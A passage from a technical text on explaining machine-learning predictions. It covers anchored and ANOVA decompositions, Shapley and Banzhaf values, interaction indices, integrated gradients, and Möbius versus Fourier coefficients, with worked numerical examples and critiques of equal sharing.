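However, an accurate integral doesn't imply an accurate approximation, because positive and negative errors can cancel. The test also favoured the centre over other anchors. The paper computed the integrals on a sparse grid, whose points each differ from the centre in only a few coordinates. It proves that, with the anchor at the grid's centre, every term of order six or more is zero at all points of this grid. The truncated sum up to order five then has exactly the same computed integral as $f$, and any remaining error comes from the difference between this grid and the finer one used for the reference value.

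Another experiment in the paper compared the anchored and ANOVA truncations directly. A particle moves under the gravity of 25 fixed bodies with uncertain masses, and the output is its kinetic energy at a fixed time. The two second-order truncations were equally accurate, and the anchored one took less than a hundredth of the computation. This is a favourable case, because the masses varied little and interactions beyond the lowest orders contributed almost nothing. Over a small range, a smooth function is nearly linear in each input, so an anchor at the mean gives nearly the same terms as ANOVA.

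The centre can also be a very poor choice. Tang, Congedo and Abgrall, in *Some Advances on Anchored ANOVA Expansion for High Order Moments Computation*, used a test function of eight uniform inputs,

$$f(x)=\prod_{j=1}^{8}\frac{|4x_j-2|+j^2}{1+j^2}.$$

Every factor has mean 1 and takes its smallest value at $x_j=\tfrac12$, so the centre is the lowest point of the whole function. The errors of the first-order truncations, as shares of the variance of $f$, are:

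| Terms | Mean squared error / variance |
| --- | --- |
| ANOVA | 1.6% |
| Anchored at $(\tfrac14,\dots,\tfrac14)$ | 1.6% |
| Anchored at a random point, on average | 6.4% |
| Anchored at the centre | 71% |

At $x_j=\tfrac14$ each factor equals its mean, so the second row matches the first. The halfway rule for products gives the same point, because each factor's mean is halfway between its extremes. Anchoring at the centre gives an error eleven times the average for a random anchor.

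Tang and colleagues used the function to study a related mistake, estimating the variance of $f$ by adding the variances of anchored terms as if they were orthogonal. The estimate was off by 6.75% with an anchor tuned to this function and by 61.6% with the centre as anchor. Including the covariances reduced the errors to 0.14% and 12.2%. Most of the remaining 12.2% arises because the calculation kept interactions only among the five most important inputs. In those interactions, the other three inputs stay at the centre, where the product of their factors is 0.94 instead of 1, which lowers the estimated variance by about 12%.

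Tang and colleagues also analysed the radiative heating of a spacecraft entering the atmosphere, using the nominal values of ten uncertain chemical reaction rates as the anchor. Leaving out the covariances raised the estimated variance from 6.91 to 8.09, which is 17% too high.

A user can compare candidate anchors by checking each truncated sum against $f$ at random points. With 20 inputs and first-order terms, testing one anchor at 100 points takes 2,101 evaluations. An anchor that gives a good approximation may still be a poor baseline for explaining a single prediction.

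The other defence of anchored terms is that the ANOVA error $e_k$ assumes exact averages, and for a black box these have to be estimated. One way to do that is to average the truncated sums from $n$ random anchors. If a single random anchor has an expected error of $Re_k$, the average of $n$ has

$$\left(1+\frac{R-1}{n}\right)e_k.$$

This holds because the truncated sums average to the ANOVA truncation, and the variance of their mean is proportional to $1/n$. For $k=1$ and a function with only pair interactions, $R=4$. Getting within 10% of the ANOVA error then takes 30 anchors and about 30 times as many evaluations as a single anchor. A single anchor that happens to be good reaches the same accuracy without those extra evaluations.

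For some functions, though, no good anchor exists. One example is the earlier step function, which is 1 only when both inputs are above one half. Its first-order ANOVA truncation has error $1/16$. Wherever the anchor lies, the first-order anchored truncation is exact on three quarters of the square and off by 1 on the remaining quarter, so its error is $1/4$. Averaging the anchored terms over four anchors, one in each quarter of the square, gives exactly the ANOVA terms.

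## From terms to a score for each input

With 20 inputs, the anchored decomposition splits one prediction into more than a million numbers. A loan applicant who asks which facts mattered usually wants one number per fact. Each input already has its own main effect, but the interactions still have to be divided among the inputs. The most widely used rule comes from game theory and divides each interaction equally among the inputs in it.

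### Inputs as players

A cooperative game assigns a worth to every group of players, or coalition, with the empty coalition worth zero. To explain $f(x)$ against an anchor $c$, treat the inputs as players. The worth of a coalition $u$ is the change in the output when its members move from their anchor values to their values in $x$:

$$\operatorname{val}(u)=f(x_u{:}c_{-u})-f(c)=\sum_{\varnothing\neq v\subseteq u}f_v(x).$$

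The second equality is the identity we used earlier to prove uniqueness. The value of all the inputs together is $f(x)-f(c)$, the gap to be explained. Game theorists call the numbers $f_v(x)$ the Möbius coefficients or Harsanyi dividends of the game.

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the total worth among the players. They join one at a time in a random order, and each receives the change in worth at the moment of joining, averaged over all $d!$ orders:

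$$\phi_j=\sum_{u\subseteq -j}\frac{|u|!\,(d-|u|-1)!}{d!}\bigl[\operatorname{val}(u\cup\{j\})-\operatorname{val}(u)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in $u$ have joined before $j$. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total worth; two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same score; a player who never changes the worth gets zero; and when two games are added together, each player's scores add too. For the game above, the rule gives Baseline Shapley, a name Mase and colleagues take from Sundararajan and Najmi.

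### The sharing theorem

The Shapley value has a much simpler form in terms of the anchored decomposition:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{u\ni j}\frac{f_u(x)}{|u|}.$$

Each input gets its main effect, half of every pair interaction it belongs to, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on.

To prove this, fix one order of joining and consider a single term $f_u(x)$. The coalition's worth includes this term only when every member of $u$ has joined, so the last member of $u$ to join receives all of $f_u(x)$ and the others receive none. In a random order, each member is equally likely to be last, so each receives $f_u(x)/|u|$ on average. Summing over all sets $u$ that contain $j$ gives the formula.

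Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, derived the theorem in the opposite order. They first divided each interaction equally among its inputs, reasoning that it would not exist without each of them, and then proved that the resulting scores are Shapley values. Their game averages over all possible values of the inputs outside the coalition, with equal weight, instead of fixing those inputs at an anchor value. Mase and colleagues gave a different proof and showed that the anchored decomposition applies even to that game. Each coalition can be written as a string of $d$ zeros and ones, with a one for each member. The worths then define a function of $d$ binary inputs, and the theorem divides the terms of that function's decomposition, anchored at the all-zero string, however the worths were obtained.

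In the running example, $f(x)=x_1+2x_2+4x_1x_2$, the terms at $(1,1)$ with the anchor at $(0,0)$ are main effects of 1 and 2 and an interaction of 4. The scores are $1+4/2=3$ and $2+4/2=4$, which add up to the rise of 7. Averaging over the two orders gives the same scores. For example, $x_1$ raises the output from 0 to 1 if it joins first and from 2 to 7 if it joins second, and the average of 1 and 5 is 3.

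With the anchor at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the main effects are 1.5 and 2 and the interaction is 1. The scores are 2 and 2.5, which add up to $7-2.5=4.5$.

Swapping the point and the anchor only reverses the signs of the scores, although it can change the main effects completely. Explaining $(0,0)$ against $(1,1)$ gives scores of $-3$ and $-4$ instead of $3$ and $4$. The signs reverse for every function because, after the swap, inputs joining in the reverse order retrace the same steps, so each gain becomes an equal loss.

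Computing the scores exactly requires evaluating $f$ at all $2^d$ hybrid points, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate them by sampling random orders. Each order needs $d-1$ evaluations besides those at $x$ and $c$, so 1,000 orders of 20 inputs take 19,002. If $f$ has no terms above order two, one order and its reverse give the exact scores. Reversing the order swaps which of any two inputs joins later, so averaging the two orders splits every pair interaction equally between its two inputs. For 20 inputs, this takes 40 evaluations instead of 1,048,576.

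### Pure, partial and full effects

Dividing each interaction equally among its inputs is one of several ways to treat interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three kinds of effect for an input. The pure effect is the main effect alone. The partial effect is the Shapley value, which uses equal shares. The full effect is the main effect plus the whole of every interaction that involves the input.

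The pure and full effects take only two evaluations each. For the pure effect, start at the anchor and change one input to its value in $x$. For the full effect, start at $x$ and change one input to its anchor value:

$$f(x)-f(c_j{:}x_{-j})=\sum_{u\ni j}f_u(x).$$

Every term without $j$ cancels in this difference, and every term with $j$ vanishes at the second point. Occlusion, applied to one input at a time, therefore measures full effects. In the running example with the anchor at $(0,0)$, the three effects at $(1,1)$ are:

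| Effect | Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure | Change one input from the anchor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Partial | Baseline Shapley | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Full | Occlusion | 5 | 6 | 11 |

Only the partial effects add up to the gap of 7. The sum of the pure effects leaves out the interaction, and the sum of the full effects includes it twice.

Occlusion can miss inputs that duplicate one another. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with the expression "1 OR 1". The result is still certain to be 1 when either value is hidden, so masking one value at a time gives both a score of zero. With the anchor at $(0,0)$, both pure effects are 1 and the interaction is $-1$, because the second 1 adds nothing to the first. Both full effects are zero, and both Shapley values are $\tfrac12$. For "1 AND 1", the pure effects are 0, the interaction is 1 and the full effects are 1. The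 Shapley values are again $\tfrac12$, so they can't distinguish AND from OR, but comparing pure and full effects can.

Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar disagreement in a language model trained to rate the sentiment of film reviews from $-1$ to 1. The model rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the baseline. The pure effects of "bad", "but" and "acting" were negative, and that of "enjoyable" was positive. In the partial effects, "enjoyable" became more positive, "bad" and "acting" became less negative, and "but" changed sign to positive. Since the partial effect is the pure effect plus shares of interactions, the interactions involving "but" must be positive on balance. The pair scores for "bad" with "but" and for "but" with "enjoyable" were both strongly positive. This fits English usage, where "but" can turn a complaint into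 a concession. With pure effects alone, "but" would have appeared to be a reason for a lower rating.

### Scores for pairs and larger groups

Shapley values don't show which inputs interact, and a list of all the terms is too long to read. Interaction indices of limited order are a compromise. They score every group of up to $k$ inputs and redistribute the higher-order terms among these groups, so that the scores still add up to $f(x)-f(c)$. The scores are the Shapley values when $k=1$ and the anchored terms when $k=d$. For values of $k$ in between, there are several ways to redistribute the higher-order terms.

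The Shapley-Taylor index leaves every term below order $k$ unchanged and divides each term above order $k$ equally among the groups of $k$ inputs inside it. The definition given by Gevaert and Saeys shows that the proof of the sharing theorem also applies here. In each order of joining, the last $k$ members to join a group of more than $k$ inputs receive the group's whole term, and every subgroup of size $k$ is equally likely to be last. For $k=2$, each of the three pairs in a three-way interaction receives a third of its term.

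Faith-SHAP, from Tsai and colleagues, chooses scores so that those of all groups inside a coalition add up to roughly that coalition's worth. It minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors over all coalitions, requiring zero error for the empty and full ones. Take $f(x)=x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, anchored at zero, where only the full coalition has any worth. By symmetry, each single input gets the same score $a$ and each pair the same score $b$, with $3a+3b=1$. The errors are $a$ for each single input and $2a+b$ for each pair, and all six have equal weight here. The total squared error is smallest at $a=-\tfrac16$ and $b=\tfrac12$. The negative scores for single inputs offset part of the overestimate for pairs.

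The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg start from the Shapley values and correct them. For $k=2$, the method first scores each pair of inputs for its interactions by treating the pair as a single player. A term of $m$ inputs that contains both then has only $m-1$ players, so the pair receives $1/(m-1)$ of the term. To keep the total unchanged, the method subtracts half of each pair's score from the Shapley value of each of its two inputs.

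For $k=2$, the three methods redistribute a higher-order interaction as follows:

| Index | Three-way term: each input | Three-way term: each pair | Four-way term: each input | Four-way term: each pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley-Taylor | $0$ | $1/3$ | $0$ | $1/6$ |
| Faith-SHAP | $-1/6$ | $1/2$ | $-1/5$ | $3/10$ |
| n-Shapley values | $-1/6$ | $1/2$ | $-1/4$ | $1/3$ |

All three give nonzero scores to the pairs in $x_1x_2x_3$, although the function's pair terms are zero. A high pair score therefore doesn't show that the two inputs interact without a third. This also applies to the sentiment example, where pair scores can include shares of interactions among three or more words.

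The full effect extends to groups as the full interaction, which is the sum of all terms whose sets contain the whole group. For a single prediction, it is the counterpart of superset importance. Computing it for a pair takes four evaluations: at $x$ itself, at $x$ with each input moved to the anchor separately, and at $x$ with both moved.

### Scores from gradients

Gradient methods use derivatives of $f$ instead of outputs at hybrid points. They are popular for neural networks, where computing all $d$ derivatives takes little more work than computing the output. The simplest method multiplies each derivative by how far the input moved, $x_j-c_j$. If $f$ is multilinear, this product is the pure effect when the derivative is taken at the anchor and the full effect when it is taken at $x$. In the running example, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1+4x_2$, which is 1 at $(0,0)$ and 5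 at $(1,1)$.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the derivative along the straight line from the anchor to $x$:

$$(x_j-c_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(c+t(x-c)\bigr)\,dt.$$

For $x_1$ in the example, this is $\int_0^1(1+4t)\,dt=3$, and for $x_2$ it is $\int_0^1(2+4t)\,dt=4$. These are also the Shapley values, and the two methods agree for every multilinear function.

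They differ when an input appears with a higher power. Take $f(x)=x_1^2x_2$ with the anchor at zero. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $2x_1x_2$, so the score of $x_1$ is

$$x_1\int_0^1 2(tx_1)(tx_2)\,dt=2x_1^2x_2\int_0^1t^2\,dt=\tfrac23x_1^2x_2,$$

and $x_2$ gets the remaining third. Baseline Shapley gives each input half, since the whole function is one interaction between two inputs.

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients differ in how they divide the terms of the Taylor series around the anchor. Each anchored term is the sum of all the Taylor terms that involve exactly its inputs, a fact Fumagalli and colleagues use to connect the anchored decomposition with Deng and colleagues' framework for gradient methods. Baseline Shapley divides this sum equally among those inputs. Integrated gradients divides each Taylor term separately, in proportion to the powers, so a term with powers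 $k_1,\dots,k_d$ gives input $j$ the share $k_j/(k_1+\dots+k_d)$. For example, $x_1$ gets two thirds of the term $x_1^2x_2$, and $x_2$ gets one third.

As a result, integrated gradients depends on how an input is encoded. If a data set records $s=x_1^2$ instead of $x_1$, the same function becomes $sx_2$ and the shares change to one half each. Baseline Shapley uses only outputs at hybrid points, so recoding an input does not change its scores. Baseline Shapley also works for functions with steps. For the function that is 1 when both inputs are above one half and 0 otherwise, every derivative that exists is zero, so integrating them gives both inputs a score of zero at $(1,1)$. Baseline Shapley with the anchor at $(0,0)$ gives each input $\tfrac12$.

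### Averaging over anchors

Interventional SHAP replaces the single anchor with a random one, $C$. The worth of a coalition is then

$$\operatorname{val}(u)=E[f(x_u{:}C_{-u})]-E[f(C)].$$

The Shapley value is linear in the worths, so each score in this game is the average of the input's Baseline Shapley scores over all anchors. Mase and colleagues use every observation in the data set as an anchor and call the result "all baseline Shapley". KernelSHAP can also do this.

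When the anchor coordinates are independent, the anchored terms average to the ANOVA terms, so interventional SHAP gives each input its ANOVA main effect at $x$ plus an equal share of each ANOVA interaction that involves it. In the running example, the Baseline Shapley score of $x_1$ at $(1,1)$ is $(1-c_1)(3+2c_2)$. Its average over uniform anchors is $\tfrac12\times4=2$, which equals the ANOVA main effect, 1.5, plus half of the interaction, which is 1. The average score of $x_2$ is 2.5. The single anchor $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ gives the same two scores because the function is multilinear. If the anchors are rows of data with dependent inputs, the scores instead divide the averaged anchored terms among the inputs.

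For independent inputs, these scores average to zero over the population, since ANOVA terms do, so averaging them cannot show which inputs matter overall. One can share out the variance instead. Let the worth of $u$ be the variance of $E[f(X)\mid X_u]$. With independent inputs, the Möbius coefficients of this game are the ANOVA variances $\sigma_u^2$, so the sharing theorem gives input $j$

$$\sum_{u\ni j}\frac{\sigma_u^2}{|u|}.$$

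These scores are called Shapley effects. In the running example they are 0.806 and 1.389, which sum to the total variance of 2.194. Each lies between the variance of the input's main effect and the total variance of the terms containing that input.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared pure and full effects on this scale for a model of California house prices. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mostly through interactions with latitude and longitude. Latitude and longitude each had a strong pure effect, but the coefficient for the pair was negative. This reflects the dependence between the two coordinates, which makes part of their information redundant. The coefficient can't be the variance of an interaction, because a variance can't be negative.

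### A decomposition and a set of weights

Many methods not based on game theory have the same structure. Gevaert and Saeys consider any explanation that removes groups of inputs, records how some behaviour of the model changes, and combines the results linearly. The behaviour can be the output, its variance or the prediction error. They prove that every such method can be specified by a behaviour, a decomposition and a set of weights.

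When the behaviour is the output, the result takes a simple form. Suppose that a method gives no credit to an input, or to any interaction involving it, when removing that input never changes anything. The score of an input is then a weighted sum of the terms that contain it. For the methods in the table, the weights depend only on the order of the term:

| Method | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
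| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One input changed from the anchor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Occlusion of one input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, averages an input's contribution over all coalitions of the other inputs with equal weight. A term of order $m$ adds to that contribution only when the coalition contains the term's other $m-1$ inputs, which is true for a fraction $1/2^{m-1}$ of the coalitions. For a three-way interaction, each input's score includes a quarter of the term, which makes three quarters in total, so the scores generally don't add up to $f(x)-f(c)$.

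The framework also covers LIME on tabular data. LIME replaces random groups of inputs with baseline values, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs and reports its coefficients. These coefficients are linear in the outputs, so each one is a weighted combination of the function's values at hybrid points. On images, LIME first divides the picture into segments, whose number varies from image to image, and the result no longer applies automatically.

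Shapley's conditions therefore fix the weights but don't determine a unique explanation, because the worths still depend on the decomposition. A condition on the game can also mean something different for $f$. For example, Gevaert and Saeys point out that $f(x)=x_1+x_2$ is symmetric in its inputs, yet Baseline Shapley gives them different scores at $x_1=x_2$ if their anchor values differ. With the anchor at $(0,\tfrac12)$, the scores at $(1,1)$ are 1 and $\tfrac12$.

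The anchored decomposition gives no credit to an input that $f$ ignores, because every term involving that input is zero. Conditional SHAP can give such an input credit, because it averages over the removed inputs given the values of those kept. Take $f(x)=x_1$, where both inputs are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. At the point $(0,1)$, conditional SHAP gives $x_2$ a score of $0.25$. Knowing that $x_2=1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ to 0.5, and learning that $x_1=0$ brings it back down.

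Strong correlation can make such scores very different from the function's own structure. Fumagalli and colleagues fitted a correctly specified model to

$$f(x)=2(x_1+x_2+x_3)+x_1x_2(1+x_3)$$

and included a fourth input with no effect. At $(1,1,1,1)$, with the anchor at zero, the function has pure effects of 2, 2, 2 and 0. With correlations of 0.9 and conditional averaging, all four inputs had equally high pure effects, because each one predicts the rest. Their full effects were small, because the other three inputs made up for the one removed. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination might want the fourth input to receive credit, since it could stand in for a protected characteristic. Somebody who wants to know which inputs the model uses would not. Cohort Shapley, the alternative that Mase and colleagues propose, also allows such indirect credit.

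The framework also lets one approximate the low-order terms as functions and then compute scores for any new $x$ as a weighted sum, without running the model again. PDD-SHAP, an earlier method by Gevaert and Saeys, does this for Shapley values, but it is accurate only if the high-order terms are small.

### The objection to equal sharing

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that equal shares say little about a model with strong interactions. Their example is a product of $d$ independent inputs, each with mean zero:

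$$f(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_d.$$

The output averages to zero whenever at least one input is unknown, so the only nonzero term is the interaction of all $d$ inputs. Every input then gets the same score, $f(x)/d$, whatever its own value. For $x_1x_2$ at $(2,10)$, both inputs score 10, although one is five times as large as the other.

They trace the problem to the fourth of Shapley's conditions, which requires scores to add when games are added. Without this condition, other rules are possible, including one that gives each inactive player its own worth and divides the rest equally among the others. For a linear model, that rule would give every active input the same score, however large its coefficient. Kumar and colleagues consider Shapley values equally uninformative for products.

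Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, give examples in which the scores conceal a difference that matters. The functions $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $x_1+2x_2x_3$ both give scores of 1, 1 and 1 at $(1,1,1)$ when the inputs are independent with mean zero. But raising $x_2$ by 0.1 raises the first function by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. In another example, an algorithm bases admissions only on gender $g$ and department $d$, each coded as $1$ or $-1$:

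$$f(g,d)=g+d-2gd.$$

The model admits an applicant if its output is positive. It outputs 0 for a woman ($g=1$) applying to department 1, so she is rejected, and 2 for a man applying there, so he is admitted. Yet both of the woman's Shapley values are zero, because each main effect of 1 cancels half of the interaction of $-2$. The pure effect of gender is 1 and its full effect is $-1$, so either would have shown that gender matters.

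One reply, the original argument for equal shares, is that setting any input of a product to zero makes the output zero, regardless of that input's size. Each input is equally necessary for the difference from the anchor, so equal credit is a reasonable way to account for that difference. Equal shares do not show which input has the steepest slope at $x$.

The equal scores also depend on placing the anchor at zero. With the anchor at $(1,1)$, the function $x_1x_2$ at $(2,10)$ has main effects of 1 and 9 and an interaction of 9. The scores are 5.5 and 13.5, so the input further from its anchor value gets more credit. But this only helps if the new anchor is a sensible point of comparison.

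A more general remedy is to report a diagnostic alongside the Shapley values. *Shapley Residuals* proposes one that measures how much an input's contribution varies with the coalition it joins. If the input has no interactions, its contribution is always the same and its residual is zero. For $x_1+2x_2x_3$, $x_1$ has a zero residual, but $x_2$ and $x_3$ don't. The pair $\{x_2,x_3\}$ also has a zero residual, so these inputs interact only with each other. The Shapley-Taylor index measures interactions within a group, whereas the residual detects interactions between the group and the remaining inputs. Computing residuals exactly requires all $2^d$ worths, so comparing pure and full effects is a much faster first check. If the two effects differ, the input has interactions at $x$, but equal effects don't rule them out because interactions can cancel.

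Another response is to choose different weights. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from Miller's 2019 review of research on how people explain things. Miller uses it to illustrate the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that people prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones. A beetle's wings grow long at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, people tend to cite the temperature, because the wings would still have grown long if one mutation had been missing, but not at a different temperature. With everything absent at the anchor, the Shapley values are $\tfrac23$ for the temperature and $\tfrac16$ for each mutation. The full effects are 1, 0 and 0, which match the explanation people prefer. But full effects also give 0 to both inputs in "1 OR 1", which is why occlusion failed there, so neither set of weights is better for every purpose.

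*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a related criticism by proving that an input irrelevant to a prediction can have a nonzero Shapley value, and can outrank a relevant input whose Shapley value is zero. An input is relevant here if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction. In "1 OR 0", the first value alone guarantees the result, so the second input is irrelevant. But if unknown values are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the Shapley values are $\tfrac38$ and $-\tfrac18$. The second is negative because learning only that this input is 0 lowers the probability that the result is 1 from $\tfrac34$ to $\tfrac12$. The score correctly measures an average change in expectation, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which values guaranteed the result.

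Practitioners often misread SHAP scores. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what the scores represent but still used them to judge whether a model was ready to deploy. An input can have a positive score even when increasing it would lower the output. For $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$ with a standard normal input, the average output is 0 and the output at $x=1$ is 2, so the score is 2. But the function has its maximum at $x=1$, so any change to the input would lower the output.

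## Masked text and images: two ways to expand the same function

Explanations of text and image models usually treat each word or image patch as an input that is either present or masked. Masking replaces a word with a placeholder token, or a patch with a blank or blurred one, and the replacement serves as the anchor value. For a fixed text of $d$ words, the model's output depends only on which words are present, and each decomposition reduces to a list of $2^d$ numbers.

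*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) uses the review "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. A sentiment model based on BERT, an early language model, rates it at $+0.98$. Masking "never" lowers the rating to $-0.96$. The words "never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative effect alone, but their interaction is strongly positive.

Let $m_j=1$ if input $j$ is present and $m_j=0$ if it is masked. The mask function is

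$$g(m)=f(x_v{:}c_{-v}),\qquad v=\{j:m_j=1\},$$

where $x$ is the text and $c$ consists of placeholders. We also write $g(v)$ for the output when exactly the inputs in $v$ are present. The six-word review has $2^6=64$ such outputs. They describe how the model treats this review and say nothing about other reviews.

### Möbius and Fourier coefficients

Anchor $g$ at the all-masked point $(0,\dots,0)$. The term for a set $u$ has to be zero whenever an input in $u$ is masked, so its only possible nonzero value is the one it takes when all of $u$ is present. Call that value $a_u$. Then

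$$g(m)=\sum_u a_u\prod_{j\in u}m_j,\qquad a_u=\sum_{v\subseteq u}(-1)^{|u|-|v|}g(v).$$

The $a_u$ are the Möbius coefficients of $g$, and they equal the anchored terms $f_u(x)$ of the original model. Each product is a logical AND, since it is 1 only if every input in $u$ is present. Fumagalli and colleagues prove the same correspondence for rules that average inputs out instead of replacing them.

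The ANOVA decomposition of $g$ needs a distribution over masks. Suppose that each input is present with probability one half, independently of the others. The analyst draws the masks, so the inputs of $g$ are independent even when the words of the text are not. Let $s_j=2m_j-1$, which is $1$ for a present input and $-1$ for a masked one. An ANOVA term averages to zero over each of its inputs, so masking any one of them has to reverse its sign. It is therefore a constant $b_u$ times a product of signs:

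$$g(m)=\sum_u b_u\prod_{j\in u}s_j,\qquad b_u=\frac1{2^d}\sum_{v\subseteq 1:d}(-1)^{|u\setminus v|}g(v).$$

The $b_u$ are the Fourier coefficients of $g$, also called Walsh coefficients. The squared product is always 1, so each non-constant term has variance $b_u^2$, and these variances add up to the variance of $g$ over random masks.

Substituting $s_j=2m_j-1$ into the Fourier expansion, or $m_j=(1+s_j)/2$ into the Möbius expansion, converts one set of coefficients into the other:

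$$a_u=2^{|u|}\sum_{v\supseteq u}(-1)^{|v|-|u|}b_v,\qquad b_u=\sum_{v\supseteq u}\frac{a_v}{2^{|v|}}.$$

The Möbius and Fourier expansions are the same polynomial expanded around different points. The Möbius expansion is centred on the all-masked point, and the Fourier expansion is centred on $(\tfrac12,\dots,\tfrac12)$, which doesn't correspond to any actual mask.

In the running example, with $x=(1,1)$ and the anchor at $(0,0)$, the outputs are 0 with both inputs masked, 1 with only $x_1$ present, 2 with only $x_2$ present and 7 with both present. The Möbius coefficients are 0, 1, 2 and 4. The Fourier coefficients are 2.5, 1.5, 2 and 1, the same as the ANOVA terms of $f$ at $(1,1)$ under uniform inputs. The two sets agree because $f$ is multilinear and the mask and input distributions both have mean one half.

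The algorithm given earlier for anchored terms computes the Möbius coefficients from a table of all $2^d$ outputs, and a small change to it gives the Fourier coefficients. Both versions are fast transforms that make one pass for each input $j$. If $p$ is an entry without $j$ and $q$ the matching entry with it, the Möbius pass replaces

$$(p,q)\to(p,\;q-p),$$

and the Fourier pass replaces

$$(p,q)\to\left(\tfrac{p+q}2,\;\tfrac{q-p}2\right).$$

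For the outputs above, the Fourier pass for $x_1$ turns the pairs $(0,1)$ and $(2,7)$ into $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(4.5,2.5)$. The pass for $x_2$ then turns $(0.5,4.5)$ into $(2.5,2)$ and $(0.5,2.5)$ into $(1.5,1)$. Each transform takes about $d\,2^d$ steps.

### AND, OR and parity

Three simple functions of $k$ inputs show how different the two lists can be. AND is 1 if all the inputs are present, OR is 1 if at least one is, and parity is 1 if an odd number are.

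AND is a single product, so it has one Möbius coefficient. Writing each factor as $(1+s_j)/2$ and multiplying out gives $2^k$ Fourier coefficients, all equal to $2^{-k}$.

OR is 0 only if every input is masked, so it equals

$$1-\prod_{j=1}^k(1-m_j)=\sum_{u\neq\varnothing}(-1)^{|u|+1}\prod_{j\in u}m_j.$$

Suppose a model classifies a review as positive if it contains any of ten words. The Möbius expansion of this rule has 1,023 nonzero coefficients, and the Fourier expansion has 1,024. Anchoring at the all-present point would leave only a constant and one ten-way interaction, because the only input not classified as positive is the one with all ten words absent.

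For parity, $1-2m_j$ is $-1$ for each present input and $1$ for each masked one, so

$$\text{parity}=\tfrac12-\tfrac12\prod_{j=1}^k(1-2m_j).$$

The product in the formula equals the product of all the $s_j$ up to sign, so parity has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient besides the constant term. Multiplying out the formula gives a Möbius coefficient of size $2^{|u|-1}$ for every nonempty set $u$.

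| Function | Nonzero Möbius coefficients | Nonzero Fourier coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND | One, equal to $1$ | $2^k$, each equal to $2^{-k}$ |
| OR | $2^k-1$, each $1$ or $-1$ | A constant of $1-2^{-k}$, and $2^k-1$ of size $2^{-k}$ |
| Parity | $2^k-1$, with sizes up to $2^{k-1}$ | A constant of $\tfrac12$, and one of size $\tfrac12$ |

For ten inputs, the largest Möbius coefficient of parity has size 512, but the large coefficients cancel, so the function is never more than 1.

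Anyone who claims that a model uses "few interactions" therefore needs to specify the expansion. By the minimality theorem, both expansions have the same highest order, but the number of terms can differ by a factor that grows exponentially with the order. The conversion formulas turn $K$ coefficients of order at most $t$ in one expansion into at most $K2^t$ in the other. For pairs and triples that factor is at most 8, so a function with few low-order interactions in one expansion has fairly few in the other.

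### Fourier main effects and the Banzhaf value

The Fourier coefficient of a single input is half the difference between the average output with the input present and the average output with it masked:

$$b_j=\tfrac12\bigl(E[g(M)\mid M_j=1]-E[g(M)\mid M_j=0]\bigr).$$

The Banzhaf value is the same difference without the factor of one half, so it equals $2b_j$. Because truncated ANOVA sums have the smallest possible mean squared error, Banzhaf values are also the slopes of the additive function that best predicts the output over all masks.

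Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, derive similar conversions for other scores. They give present inputs the sign $-1$, which reverses the sign of every Fourier coefficient of odd order. In the notation used here, the Banzhaf interaction index of a group $u$ is $2^{|u|}b_u$, and the Shapley value is

$$\phi_j=2\sum_{\substack{v\ni j\\|v|\text{ odd}}}\frac{b_v}{|v|}.$$

Only sets of odd size contribute to the Shapley value. A product of an even number of signs is 1 both when all inputs are present and when all are masked, so it adds nothing to the total that the Shapley value divides among the inputs. For the AND of three inputs, where every $b_v$ is $\tfrac18$, each input has a Banzhaf value of $\tfrac14$ and a Shapley value of $2(\tfrac18+\tfrac1{24})=\tfrac13$, as the equal-sharing rule requires.

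### How many large coefficients do trained networks have?

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has argued in more than 20 papers that a few Möbius coefficients, which the group calls Harsanyi interactions, are enough to explain a trained network's output on a given example. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) reported that most coefficients were close to zero and that different examples of the same category shared many of the large ones. In *HarsanyiNet* (2023), the group computed all $2^d$ coefficients for further networks and again found only a few large ones.

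Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tried to prove that this has to happen. They make three assumptions:

- No interaction has an order above some limit $M$.
- The average output over all masks with $m$ inputs present never falls as $m$ grows.
- The average output doesn't fall too fast as inputs disappear. With $m'$ inputs present instead of $m$, it is at least $(m'/m)^p$ times as large, for some constant $p$.

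They measure outputs relative to the all-masked text. Under these assumptions, they bound the number of order-$k$ coefficients larger than a threshold $\tau$ by a quantity that grows like

$$\frac{d^{\,p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta|}.$$

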